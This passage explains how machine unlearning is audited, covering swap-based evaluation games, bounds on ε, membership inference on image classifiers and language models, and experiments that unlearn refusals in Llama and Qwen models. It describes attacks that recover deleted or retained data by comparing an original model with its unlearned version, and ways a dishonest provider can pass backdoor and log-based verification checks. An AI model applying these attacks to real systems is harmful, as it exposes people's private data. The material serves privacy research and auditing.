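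With that condition, the hypothesis resembles Koloskova and colleagues' definition, which allows any algorithm that never sees the forget set as the reference. An auditor who does not know the recipe can then compare unlearned models with each other, as described earlier. Retraining for any number of epochs passes this comparison because it produces the same distribution of models whichever forget set was deleted.

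### Swapping the forget set and the test set

Tu, Hu and Ma (2025), in *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, use this symmetry in a game between an unlearning algorithm and an attacker. They first posted the work in 2024 as *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*. The game has three steps:

1. Split the data at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the last two equal in size.
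2. Train an original model on the retain and forget sets, then unlearn the forget set.
3. Give the attacker the unlearned model and some examples, which come either all from the forget set or all from the test set. The attacker guesses which.

The attacker's *advantage* is how much more often they answer "forget set" when that is correct than when it is wrong, averaged over all possible splits. The algorithm's score is 1 minus the best attacker's advantage. Trying every split is impractical, so Tu and colleagues use a pair of splits in which the forget set and the test set are swapped.

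Six examples, A to F, illustrate the need for the swap. To an attacker examining a retrained model, examples A, E and F happen to look like training data, while B, C and D do not. Two imperfect unlearning algorithms make the deleted examples look slightly more like training data, one more than the other. The table shows the attacker's advantage for each forget set.

| Method | A, B, C deleted | D, E, F deleted | Average |
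|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Weak remaining trace | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Strong remaining trace | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

With only D, E and F deleted, all three methods look equally bad, even though one of them is retraining. The average ranks them correctly. It is always zero for retraining, because the model has the same distribution in both splits and any bias towards particular examples cancels out. The proof assumes only that the model depends on nothing but the retain set, so it covers every training recipe that meets this condition, including the two that the two-sample test flagged.

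The two splits must be exact swaps of each other. If two random splits overlap, an attacker can memorise which examples are in the forget set both times and win without looking at the model.

### Results of the game

Tu and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, deleting 10% of the training data and averaging over three models per split. This required six original models, while the experiment by Ribero and colleagues used thousands. Retraining scored 0.993, selective synaptic dampening 0.888, no unlearning 0.587, and retraining only the network's last layer 0.576. The ranking of methods stayed mostly the same across network sizes and amounts of data.

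The score also fell as the privacy of the original training weakened. Models with no unlearning scored 0.972 after differentially private training with ε = 50, and 0.932 with ε = 600.

The score of 0.587 for an untouched model seems far too high. Tu and colleagues attribute it partly to weak attackers, which judge one example at a time instead of combining evidence from many. The score for dampening may also be too high. Tu and colleagues report that, in the same experiment, a random deleted image looked more like training data than a random test image 75.6% of the time after dampening and 51.2% after retraining. The 75.6% figure is possible only if some threshold flags deleted images at least 30 percentage points more often than test images. An attacker using that threshold would lower the score for dampening to about 0.70 or less.

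The advantage has a link to ε. Tu and colleagues prove that for an algorithm with a certified ε and δ, the advantage is at most 2(1 − (2 − 2δ)/(e^ε + 1)). With δ = 0 this limit reaches 1 at an ε of about 1.1. Since no advantage can exceed 1, the formula cannot refute any larger ε. A tighter limit follows from the rule that the two unlearned models in a swap are within 2ε of each other. With δ = 0, the advantage a then satisfies

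a ≤ (e^(2ε) − 1)/(e^(2ε) + 1), which means that ε ≥ ½ · ln((1 + a)/(1 − a)).

The model with no unlearning applied has an advantage of 0.413, which implies an ε of at least 0.44 before allowing for sampling error. Even for this model, these attackers could not refute a claim of ε = 1. In the audits of many deletions described earlier, combining thousands of weak guesses gave lower bounds on ε of about 80 for heuristic methods. The game's score is useful for ranking algorithms with little compute, but it is a weak way to refute a certificate when the attackers judge single examples.

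Tu and colleagues also tried the certified method of Guo and colleagues on a linear classifier of handwritten 3s and 8s. As expected, the advantage fell with ε, from 0.010 at ε = 0.8 to 0.003 at ε = 0.3, compared with 0.002 for retraining. But the tighter formula would allow an advantage of up to 0.66 at ε = 0.8.

*Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) trains no additional models and instead tests the unlearned model's outputs for statistical dependence. This avoids having to choose a retraining recipe, but it omits the comparison with retraining that the formal definition of unlearning is based on.

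### Influence that a swap or a retrained model can miss

The game assumes that the forget set is a random sample, and Tu and colleagues say that their proofs do not easily extend to other requests, such as deleting a whole class. The swap also cannot detect whether the model retains information that the forget set and the test set share. Suppose all the deleted photographs show cats, the test photographs show other cats, and the retain set has no cats. An unlearning algorithm might remove the details of each deleted photograph but leave the model able to recognise cats. The attacker would see no difference between the two sets, and the algorithm would get a perfect score. A retrained model would not recognise cats, so comparing the two models would reveal the failure.

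A retrained model is the wrong standard when the forget set is incomplete. If a developer has found only some of the examples that an attacker planted, a model retrained without those is still influenced by the rest. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which algorithms designed to remove listed examples failed badly in this situation. For removing a behaviour, they propose comparing with a model trained without any of the examples that show it. The developer often cannot list all of those examples. For a general ability such as detecting edges in images, there may be no natural set of examples to leave out, and so no retrained model to compare with.

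## What does a passed audit prove?

A passed audit shows only that one attack, on certain outputs from a certain number of models, produced too little evidence to reject the claim. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* reports that its low bounds for certified algorithms "do not falsify" their guarantees, which is weaker than confirming them. An audit that does reject a claim is easy to interpret. If the true ε is 1, an audit at 95% confidence has at most a 5% chance of reporting an ε_LB as high as 2.2.

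The value of a pass depends on how often the same audit would fail a faulty algorithm. With 5,000 samples, the kernel test described earlier flagged the faulty mechanism SVT3 in only 17.5% of trials. If the test passes correct mechanisms 95% of the time, and the initial probability of such a fault is 50%, a pass lowers that probability to 46%. Auditors can measure the detection rate by planting a fault and checking how often the audit finds it. The weakened version of model clipping described earlier was such a fault, and the audit barely detected it.

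### An upper limit for one rule only

An auditor can calculate an upper limit, but only for the rule the audit used. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unlearned models and 50 of 1,000 retrained ones exceed the threshold for the woman's photograph. The Clopper-Pearson limits for each rate are 3.7% and 6.5%, so with 95% confidence unlearned models exceed the threshold at most 1.75 times as often as retrained ones. A claim of ε = 1 allows 2.7 times, so testing more models at this threshold is very unlikely to refute it. Testing another threshold, another photograph or a pattern across several outputs might still refute the claim.

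Even perfect knowledge of the outputs would not give an upper bound on the ε of the models themselves. By the post-processing rule, the divergence between outputs never exceeds the divergence between models, but it can be far smaller. For example, an algorithm could retrain without the deleted photographs and then write them into parameters that the network never uses. The resulting model's outputs would have the same distribution as those of a retrained model, so the hockey-stick divergence between outputs would be zero at every ε, and an auditor with unlimited models and queries would find nothing. But the divergence between the parameters would be 1, because anyone who opened the file could see the photographs.

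A company that never releases its model's parameters may argue that only the outputs matter. The relevant quantity is then the divergence between the models' outputs on all possible inputs, taken together. Auditors test only a small selection of inputs, so, again by the post-processing rule, the divergence between the outputs they see can be smaller than the full divergence. For example, a model might reveal a photograph only in response to an input that nobody tried.

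### Rare events and small values of δ

If an event has probability p in each model, an auditor who tests N models has a (1 − p)^N chance of never seeing it. For p = 0.00001, a typical value of δ, the auditor needs about 300,000 models to reduce this chance to 5%. With 1,000 unlearned models, the chance of seeing the event at all is 1%. The NeurIPS competition allowed about 56 seconds for each unlearning run. At that speed, 300,000 runs would take 194 days on one machine, not counting the time to train the original models.

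A single sighting would not refute a claim of δ = 0.00001 either, because the claim allows the event to occur with that probability. Larger violations are easier to detect. Suppose unlearned models leak a secret code with probability 0.0001, ten times the allowed δ, and no retrained model could guess the code. In 30,000 runs the auditor can expect three leaks, while the claim allows an average of 0.3. Two leaks are enough to reject the claim at the 5% level, and the auditor has an 80% chance of seeing at least that many. The same audit could hardly distinguish a δ of 0.00001 from 0.00002.

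### What black-box tests of privacy can establish

Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, asked how many runs it takes to verify a privacy claim when the tester can run the algorithm but not inspect it. Their tester must accept an algorithm that satisfies the claim at least two thirds of the time, and must reject, at least as often, any algorithm that misses the claim by more than a tolerance α. Their results are about differential privacy, but the same limits apply to testing an unlearned model against a retrained one, because the hard part is comparing two distributions.

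No finite number of runs can by itself verify a claim with δ = 0. Suppose unlearned models give some answer once in a billion runs. If retrained models give it once in two billion runs, the ratio is 2, which a claim of ε = 1 allows. If retrained models give it once in a billion billion runs, the ratio is a billion and the true ε is about 21. An auditor would need billions of retrained models to tell these cases apart, and even more if the answer were rarer. Gilbert and McMillan's proof uses a similar pair of cases. An audit can refute such a claim, but it can verify one only with extra information, such as a description of the algorithm and a guarantee that no output is extremely rare.

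For claims with δ above zero, a finite number of runs is enough, but the worst case takes at least about 1/α² runs. To detect that the true δ is twice the claimed one, the auditor needs a tolerance α about as small as δ, so the audit takes about 1/δ² runs. This is far more than for the leaked code, because the excess probability may be part of a common output. Suppose half of the retrained models give some answer. A claim of ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 then requires that at least 45.241% of unlearned models not give that answer, so at most 54.759% can. Doubling δ raises this limit to 54.760%, and telling the two rates apart takes billions of models.

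The number of runs needed also grows almost in proportion to the number of possible outputs, and a single 32-bit parameter can take about four billion values. Without further assumptions, an auditor therefore can't test the distribution of the parameters directly and has to reduce each model to a few numbers, which may discard the evidence.

Gilbert and McMillan also prove that verifying a claim is at least as hard as breaking it. Suppose a test needs only r models of each kind, and take any algorithm that misses the claim by more than α. An observer receives r models that are either all unlearned or all retrained, retrains r more, and runs the test on the two groups. If the models received were retrained, both groups have the same distribution and the test will probably accept. If they were unlearned, it will probably reject. The observer can therefore usually tell which kind they received.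 So a test with r models can exist only if r models are enough to tell unlearned from retrained for every algorithm that misses the claim by more than α.

This is a problem for differential privacy, which is meant to protect people even after many analyses of the same data. It is less of a problem for unlearning, because an attacker often sees only one model from each deletion, while an auditor can train thousands.

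### One rule for all examples

These limits apply to the best possible test, but most evaluations of unlearning have used much weaker ones. A common one is a *population attack*, which applies the same rule to every example. This works badly because some examples are much easier to classify than others. Suppose retrained models have an average logit of 6 on a typical photograph and 0 on an unusual one, unlearned models have averages of 7 and 1, and all the standard deviations are 0.5. An attacker with a separate threshold for each photograph correctly identifies whether a model was retrained or unlearned 84% of the time. A single threshold can work well for only one of the photographs, so its accuracy is at most about 67%.

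Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 and ran each unlearning algorithm on 40 forget sets of 200 images per classifier. Their *per-example attack* fits two bell curves for each image, one to the logits of 128 models that had unlearned it and one to those of 128 models that had never trained on it. Before any unlearning, both the population attack and the per-example attack were over 78% accurate. After the best unlearning algorithms, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which suggests that unlearning had nearly succeeded. But the per-example attack's advantage over guessing was two to three times that of the population attack.

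Both attacks ranked the algorithms in a similar order, so an attack that takes little compute may be good enough for choosing between them, but it is a poor basis for telling someone that their data are gone. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise warn that a weak attack's failure is little evidence that unlearning worked.

Hayes and colleagues found a similar gap with PaLM 2, a Google language model. They trained it on 300 invented prompts and answers, then made it unlearn 100 at a time. When the answers were private facts or false statements, the per-example attack was at least 80% accurate throughout unlearning. Random strings were hardest to recognise after two epochs of unlearning. By the tenth epoch, the attack worked as well on them as it had before unlearning, because the model now gave them such abnormally low probabilities that they were easy to identify.

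An algorithm that stops at the same moment for all examples is therefore likely to stop too early for some and too late for others. Hayes and colleagues also tried dropping each string from the unlearning process once it had become improbable enough. The probabilities of many dropped strings kept falling anyway as the model unlearned the others, and the attack was still right more than 75% of the time.

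The per-example attack is not the strongest possible one either, so an algorithm that passes it might fail a stronger one. The attack assumes that the logits are normally distributed, and Hayes and colleagues warn that an unlearning algorithm could break this assumption.

### Examples that are hard to forget

The choice of examples can matter as much as the choice of attack. Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, selected 600 *vulnerable* images from CIFAR-10, which an ordinary membership inference attack recognised easily, and 600 *protected* ones, which it hardly recognised. They compared forget sets made up of different kinds of images. The table shows the share of deleted images that their attack identified at a false positive rate of 1%. Gradient ascent here includes further training on the retain set, and SCRUB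 pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones.

| Images in the forget set | Images attacked | Gradient ascent | SCRUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | random | 7% | 3% |
| Vulnerable only | vulnerable | 6% | 5% |
| Vulnerable and protected | protected | 0% | 0% |
| Vulnerable and protected | vulnerable | 22.75% | 8.53% |

The percentages are rough, since 1% of a few hundred images is only a few images, but the difference within the mixed forget set is large. After gradient ascent, the attack identified more than a fifth of the vulnerable images and none of the protected ones. Averaging over the two groups would understate the risk to people in the vulnerable group by about half.

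Vulnerable images were also easier to identify when the model unlearned them as part of the mixed forget set than when it unlearned them alone. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this is because each training step averages over a batch, so the images that are easy to forget dilute the change needed to forget the others. An audit with one kind of deletion request may therefore provide little evidence about another.

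The formal definition covers every forget set, but a random sample of requests can support only a weaker claim. If 300 randomly chosen requests show no failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that at most 1% of such requests fail, assuming the audit would have caught any failure. Gilbert and McMillan study a relaxed definition of this kind, which lets the guarantee fail for a small share of inputs. The requests that fail could still be the ones from people with unusual data, who would be harmed most.

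### People who did not ask for deletion

Unlearning can also make other people's data easier to recognise. Hayes and colleagues ran their attack on retained images before and after unlearning. The attack became more successful on nearly 70% of these images when the unlearning method combined gradient ascent on the forget set with training on the retain set. This is probably because many algorithms train further on the retain set, which can make the model memorise more of it.

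Honest retraining may have a similar effect. Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* that an attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers flagged 80.3% of the retained images as training data before deletion and 90.9% after retraining. On three other image datasets, the share rose by 7 to 11 percentage points. These are only true positive rates, so if the attack also flagged more images that neither model had seen, part of the increase would not be a loss of privacy. Some loss is still plausible, because a model with less training data tends to fit each remaining example more closely.

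No unlearning audit would flag this, because retraining is the standard for comparison. The definition of unlearning does not guarantee that people in the retain set are as safe as they were before the removal.

Unlearned and retrained models must treat retained examples alike, but auditors who query only the forget set cannot check this. Naderloui and colleagues tested unusual, vulnerable images that nobody had asked to delete. Retrained models classified 96% of them correctly, but models unlearned with four heuristic algorithms averaged only 65%. The heuristic algorithms had damaged what the models learned from these images.

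The effect on retained examples matters most when the company has promised differential privacy to everyone. In *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, Gu, He and Chen (2025) trained models with a proven ε of 2 and applied three heuristic unlearning algorithms. The deleted examples all became harder to recognise, but the privacy loss for some retained examples appeared to exceed the promised ε. This happened to more retained examples when the forget set consisted of the examples most at risk. Earlier work had found the same pattern without unlearning and named it the "privacy onion", because removing the most exposed layer of examples exposes the next one.

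The experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Gu and colleagues estimated each example's ε from about 250 models trained with it and 250 trained without it. They used the threshold with the largest ratio of true to false positives, without confidence limits. Even if the models reveal nothing about an example, there is a 2% chance that at most one of its nine highest scores comes from a model trained without it. Some threshold then gives an estimate of at least ln 8, or 2.1, which is above the promised limit of 2. The paper also states its criterion inconsistently, sometimes comparing ε with the logarithm of the ratio and sometimes with the ratio. The logarithm is correct, so at ε = 2 the ratio can be as high as 7.4.

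A stronger argument, which needs no experiment, is that the original privacy proof covers only the noisy training. If an unlearning algorithm then reads the retained records again without adding noise, that step is not post-processing, so the proof no longer applies to the result. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differentially private training for the further steps on those records.

### Observers who kept the original model

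The (ε, δ) inequality applies only to an observer who sees the unlearned model but not the original. Even exact unlearning offers no protection against someone who has both models and can compare them. Suppose a company publishes the average salary of 100 employees, which is €50,000. One employee asks for deletion, and the company correctly publishes the new average of €49,500 for the other 99. Anyone who saw both figures can subtract 99 × 49,500 from 100 × 50,000 and learn that the deleted salary was €99,500, which they could not have worked out before the deletion.

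Attacks on trained models use the same idea. Fu and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Chen and others that trains a classifier on the output probabilities of both models to infer whether an example has been deleted. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* cites that attack and 2024 work by Bertran and others as examples of using the difference between the models to infer or reconstruct deleted data.

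Fu and colleagues extended the attack to classify images as deleted, retained or never seen. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The test used SISA, an unlearning method that is exact because it retrains the affected sub-models from scratch. An auditor who examined only the unlearned models should find nothing wrong with them.

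Retained data are exposed too. Fu and colleagues identified retained examples more accurately with both the original and the unlearned model than with either one alone. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) likewise reports better results for its own measure than for either model's confidence.

How realistic it is for an observer to compare the original model with the unlearned one depends on how the company releases its models. Anyone who downloaded the original can keep it. If the company runs the model on its own servers, an attacker needs answers saved from before the deletion. Naderloui and colleagues consider it more realistic that an attacker can access only the unlearned model, and most audits assume the same.

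Differentially private training does protect against the comparison. If the company retrains independently without the woman's record, the retrained model has the same distribution whether or not she was in the original data. So if the original training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the pair of models satisfies it for her record with the same ε and δ. Fu and colleagues also tested less demanding defences and found that *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training, gave the best balance between protection and accuracy.

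### One released model

So far we have assumed that the auditor can rerun the algorithm with new seeds and new forget sets. But a person who has asked for deletion wants to know whether the one model the company released still carries traces of their data.

One model can occasionally refute a claim. Suppose a data owner hides a random 20-digit code in a record, then asks for the record's deletion. A retrained model would produce the code in response to a fixed prompt with a probability of about 10^−20. Even under a claim of ε = 10, the probability for an unlearned model can be at most about 2 × 10^−16, plus δ. If the released model produces the code, the claim is almost certainly false. Ordinary data rarely give such strong evidence. In the age predictor example, a claim of ε = 1 allows 14% of unlearned models to be more than 90% confident about the woman's age group, so one confident model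 is no reason to reject the claim.

If the released model does not produce the code, the data owner learns much less. The model may have memorised other records, or the company may ignore a random 1% of requests and have handled this one properly. A successful audit of the algorithm does not rule out these possibilities, because it does not show whether the company ran that algorithm on this model.

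### The same weights with and without an example

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's parameters can never prove whether a particular example was used in training. Each training step uses the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average, just as 2 and 4 have the same average as 1 and 5. Training on batches without the woman's photograph might therefore produce practically the same parameters as training on batches that include it.

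They prove that such substitutes exist for any error tolerance above zero, if the batches are large enough and there is enough data to draw on. In an experiment with a small classifier of handwritten digits and batches of 1,000 images, a substituted step moved the parameters by only about 0.000001.

If a model counts as unlearned whenever training without the photograph could have produced its parameters, the company could leave the original model unchanged and call it unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that only an algorithm can meet a definition of unlearning, and that the only claim a company can offer for audit is that it used a particular algorithm.

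The argument defeats definitions based on which parameters are possible. It is weaker against (ε, δ)-indistinguishability, which compares how probable the parameters are when the training algorithm draws its batches at random. A hand-picked series of batches may be possible under honest training but extremely improbable. Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could change how it samples batches to make the distributions match too. But that would adapt the training to the forget set, which a fixed reference algorithm rules out.

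Nobody can tell from the final parameters which algorithm the company ran. Thudi and colleagues point out that this problem also applies to certified unlearning, where somebody has to check that the company used the certified algorithm.

### Providers who cheat

A company has reasons to cheat, since skipping the deletion saves computation and may keep the model more accurate. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines two ways to catch it. In *backdoor verification*, data owners plant distinctive records, like the 20-digit code, and test for them after deletion. In *reproducing verification*, the company supplies a log of its retraining, and a verifier recomputes the steps and checks that none of them used the deleted data. Zhang and colleagues showed, with proofs and experiments, that a dishonest company can pass both checks while its model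 keeps information from the deleted data.

Even if the log in such a case is accurate and every step uses only retained data, the provider can let the deleted data influence how it carries out those steps. This violates the condition that the retraining recipe must not depend on the forget set, but a list of the examples used in each step does not reveal the violation. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* assumes a more powerful provider, who can also alter the logs or fine-tune the finished model until it passes the verifier's checks.

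### What records can add

Records of the procedure could in principle establish an upper bound on ε, which outputs cannot. If a company can prove that it retrained from scratch on the retain set with a recipe fixed in advance, ε is zero and nobody needs to test the outputs. If it can prove that it ran a certified algorithm with the required noise, the algorithm's proof gives the upper bound. Gilbert and McMillan's results also support giving auditors more information, since even an untrusted description of an algorithm reduces the number of runs needed for verification.

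It is hard to make the records trustworthy. Thudi and colleagues point out that a ban on changing a log would not help, because the company could write a new one. Zhang and colleagues describe two stronger proposals. Weng and others run the unlearning inside trusted hardware, and Eisenhofer and others use cryptographic proofs that the company carried out each calculation as stated. Both remove the tolerance for small numerical errors that a forger could exploit. But one of Zhang and colleagues' attacks passes even when the verifier allows no error, because the company actually carries out the steps in the log.

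A remedy must also remove the provider's choices. After the provider has committed to a dataset and a training procedure, an outside party could set the random seed that determines the batches. Zhang and colleagues note that training on the full dataset at every step leaves no choice of batches to manipulate, although this is rarely practical for large networks.

Even then, a proof covers only the records it lists. If the company holds a second copy of the woman's photograph under another name, it can train on that copy and still truthfully prove that it never used the first. Thudi and colleagues therefore expect verifiable training to need controls on where the data came from.

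Certified algorithms are harder to verify because the verifier has to know that the company added the noise, but the noise must stay secret from anyone who might subtract it. A cryptographic proof can in principle show that the noise was added without revealing it. Recomputing the steps would reveal the noise, take as much work as the original run, and give the verifier access to the data of people who remain in the training set.

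Even a perfect record of how a heuristic algorithm was run does not establish an upper bound on ε, because no theorem derives one from the algorithm's settings. The record can prove, for example, that the company ran gradient ascent for five epochs with a certain step size, which lets an auditor rerun exactly the same procedure and look for violations.

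## What changes for large language models?

Rerunning training hundreds of times is practical for a small image classifier but not for a large language model. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Developers usually *pretrain* it in one long run on text from the web, then *fine-tune* it in several shorter rounds on selected data.

For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained over 4,000 language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each attack used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a dataset. If 64 of those models had trained on a given document and 64 had not, an auditor could not get a lower bound ε_LB above 2.8, even with no mistakes.

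The computation needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The main experiments used about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. Training 128 models with 1 billion parameters each therefore takes about as much computation as training one model with 11 billion. Training 128 models with 70 billion parameters each takes about as much as training one with 800 billion.

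### How large the audited and certified models are

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a valid ε_LB for unlearning on a language model with billions of parameters. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* includes only one text model, the small network trained on Shakespeare's plays, and audits only heuristic methods on it.

Certified unlearning has been applied to image classifiers with millions of parameters, but with a large loss of accuracy. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, applied the gradient-clipping method described earlier to ViT-Tiny, a classifier with between five and six million parameters. The certificate compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and did not recover after 300 further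 training steps. The length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so with the same noise per parameter, it would be about 13 times as long for a model with a billion parameters.

Dolgova and Stich greatly reduce the damage by adding noise to one block of parameters at a time. They also replace the worst-case distance between the original and retrained models with an estimate of the actual distance, so the certificate holds only if the estimate is right. Estimating that distance for a language model would itself require retraining. They say certified unlearning is still limited in very large models.

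*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) offers a formal guarantee for language models. The developer first trains a protected base model, either with DP-SGD or on text in which a random mechanism has replaced revealing words with similar ones. After a deletion request, the developer fine-tunes on the retain set. If fine-tuning starts from the protected model, the result keeps the base model's ε under the post-processing rule. Al Mahmud and colleagues report performance similar to retraining with about half the computation. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) identifies the effect of noise on performance as the main limitation of such approaches.

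Neither DP-SGD nor word replacement gives a strong guarantee for a large forget set. For a request to delete k documents, group privacy multiplies the ε of DP-SGD by k. With word replacement, ε adds up across words, so a document with 50 replaced words at ε = 1 each has a total ε of 50. The rest of the document enters training unchanged, so the word-replacement guarantee limits what can be learned from the model about the replaced words, but not how much the model differs from one that never trained on the document.

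The PaLM 2 experiment in the previous section gives a rough lower bound on ε for a much larger model. If the two kinds of model were equally common in the test, the attack's accuracy of at least 80% on private facts implies an ε of at least ln 4, or about 1.4, with δ = 0 and before allowing for sampling error. The experiment used invented text from fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence about deleting pretraining data.

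### Why the order of training matters

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, found that training in stages creates another obstacle. They studied *local* unlearning algorithms, which use only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent is the simplest example. These algorithms are attractive for language models because reprocessing even a small part of the retain set can take too much compute.

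Their theorem is about linear regression, where each prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. The model is overparameterised, meaning that it has more weights than it needs to fit the data, so many different sets of weights give almost the same predictions on the training examples. Training has two stages, with datasets A and B. Each stage minimises the squared error on its dataset plus a penalty for moving away from the previous weights. One model trains on A and then B, and the other on B and then A. Both then take the same gradient ascent steps on the same forget set. The proof has four steps:

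1. The two models start unlearning with different weights. If the data come from continuous distributions, the probability that both orders give the same weights is zero. The probability that the difference has no component along the forget examples is also zero.
2. Let Δ_t be the difference between the two models' weights after t ascent steps. Subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers and leaves Δ_t = (I + M)Δ_(t−1), where M = (2η/k)XᵀX. Here η is the step size, k the number of forget examples and X the table of their inputs.
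3. The part of Δ_0 at right angles to the forget examples never changes. The part along them grows at every step, and after t steps it is at least (1 + ρ)^t times as large, where ρ is a positive number that depends on M and Δ_0.
4. A random test set with at least k examples reveals this difference in the predictions. After enough steps, the average squared distance between the two models' predictions is therefore at least a constant times (1 + ρ)^(2t).

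For example, suppose the forget set is a single example whose input vector has length 1, and η is 0.05. Each step then multiplies the difference along that vector by 1.1. After 50 steps, the difference is 117 times as large and its square is about 14,000 times as large.

The retrained model does not change, so after enough steps, at most one of the two unlearned models can make nearly the same predictions as it. If both did, they would also make nearly the same predictions as each other, which is impossible by then.

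Giving each training order its own retrained model as a reference would not help in the long run. The two retrained models are a fixed distance apart while the unlearned ones keep separating, so at least one unlearned model must end up far from its own reference. But the theorem does not rule out success for an algorithm that stops after a few steps, and developers do stop early because long gradient ascent ruins a model.

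### Experiments on Llama and Qwen models

Yu and colleagues therefore tested short runs of unlearning. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on four datasets: general instructions, facts about invented authors, maths problems and refusals of harmful requests. They kept the first three in the same order and placed the refusals first, second, third or last. They then ran one epoch of unlearning on each model to remove the refusals. Retraining without the refusals would use the same data in the same order in all four cases, so a method that matched retraining should give the same result wherever the refusals had been placed.

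The table shows how far gradient ascent reduced the average log probability of a refusal, for each position of the refusals in training.

| Model | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 7.9 | 5.3 | 6.3 | 0.2 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 14.9 | 7.2 | 8.2 | 2.9 |
| Llama, 13 billion | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.7 | −0.9 |

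Refusals were hardest to unlearn when the model had learned them last. In that case, gradient ascent even made refusals more likely in the largest Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also tested two variants of gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. Refusals learned last showed the smallest reduction in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although they mention only one of the two exceptions in the text of the paper. The side effect of gradient ascent on maths accuracy also varied between training orders, by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama and 28 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

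These experiments show that the order matters, but not how close any of the models came to a retrained model, because Yu and colleagues did not make that comparison. They could repeat runs with different seeds only for the smallest models, so some of the differences at 13 and 14 billion parameters may be due to chance.

The theorem also has a narrow scope. Yu and colleagues exclude algorithms that use the retain set, training procedures designed for later unlearning, and certified methods. The proof covers only gradient ascent on a linear model. In a summary for Google Research, Ribero makes the broader claim that a model can never perfectly forget data by changing its current settings unless it retraces every step of its training. Ribero then narrows this to "standard, local unlearning algorithms", which is closer to the theorem. The broader claim is false for least-squares regression, where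 a Newton step on the retain set reaches the retrained solution without retracing any training steps.

The theorem concerns a difference that comes from the order of training, so it does not support the summary's further conclusion that a two-sample test can always find a dependence on the forget set. An unlearned model can differ from the retrained one without revealing anything about the deleted examples.

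### What to delete when facts repeat

Deletion requests about text often concern a fact rather than a document. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, points out that such a request need not identify any part of the training data, because the fact may come from unknown records. The fact may also be absent from the training data and stored instead in a memory that the system built up after release.

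Suppose a woman asks a company to delete a blog post containing her address, which also appears in three public registers in the retain set. Models retrained without the post might still output the address in 40% of runs. Unlearned models that do the same match the retraining standard, although the woman would call this a failure. If the company instead trains its model to refuse questions about her address, she may be satisfied, but the model no longer behaves like a retrained one. If unlearned models refuse 95% of the time and retrained models 1%, ε must be at least ln 95, or about 4.6, with δ = 0.

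The company could add the registers to the forget set. Exact copies are fairly easy to find, but paraphrases and translations are harder, and a model may be able to infer an address from other facts. Private training has the same problem, because its ε is set for single documents, and the ε for an address grows with the number of documents that contain it.

Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that privacy and copyright law do not require complete removal. For copyright, they consider it enough to prevent word-for-word reproduction. That standard is much weaker than full erasure as the EDPB describes it, which includes removing the data's influence on the model.

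Another experiment by Yu and colleagues shows how the two aims can conflict. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, and then made it unlearn one of the wordings. They repeated this for all six orders of training. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both wordings became less likely. In the other four, only the unlearned wording did. Yu and colleagues call this second result "superficial" and generally undesirable. It looks worse for safety, but it is closer to the formal standard, because the other wording was still in the retain set and a retrained model would have learned it.

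### Membership inference on language models

A membership inference attack on pretraining data has little to detect. Hayes and colleagues measured success by the *AUC*, the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training document than to a random document from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Each model in the table was trained on its data for a single pass.

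| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

With δ = 0, a claim of ε allows an AUC of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An AUC of 0.553 is therefore consistent with any ε of at least 0.21, and the highest AUC in the table with any ε of at least 0.84, even though none of these models had unlearned anything. If a company ignored a request to delete one pretraining document, AUCs in this range could not refute a claim of ε = 1. However, AUC is an average, and an attack may do much better on some documents.

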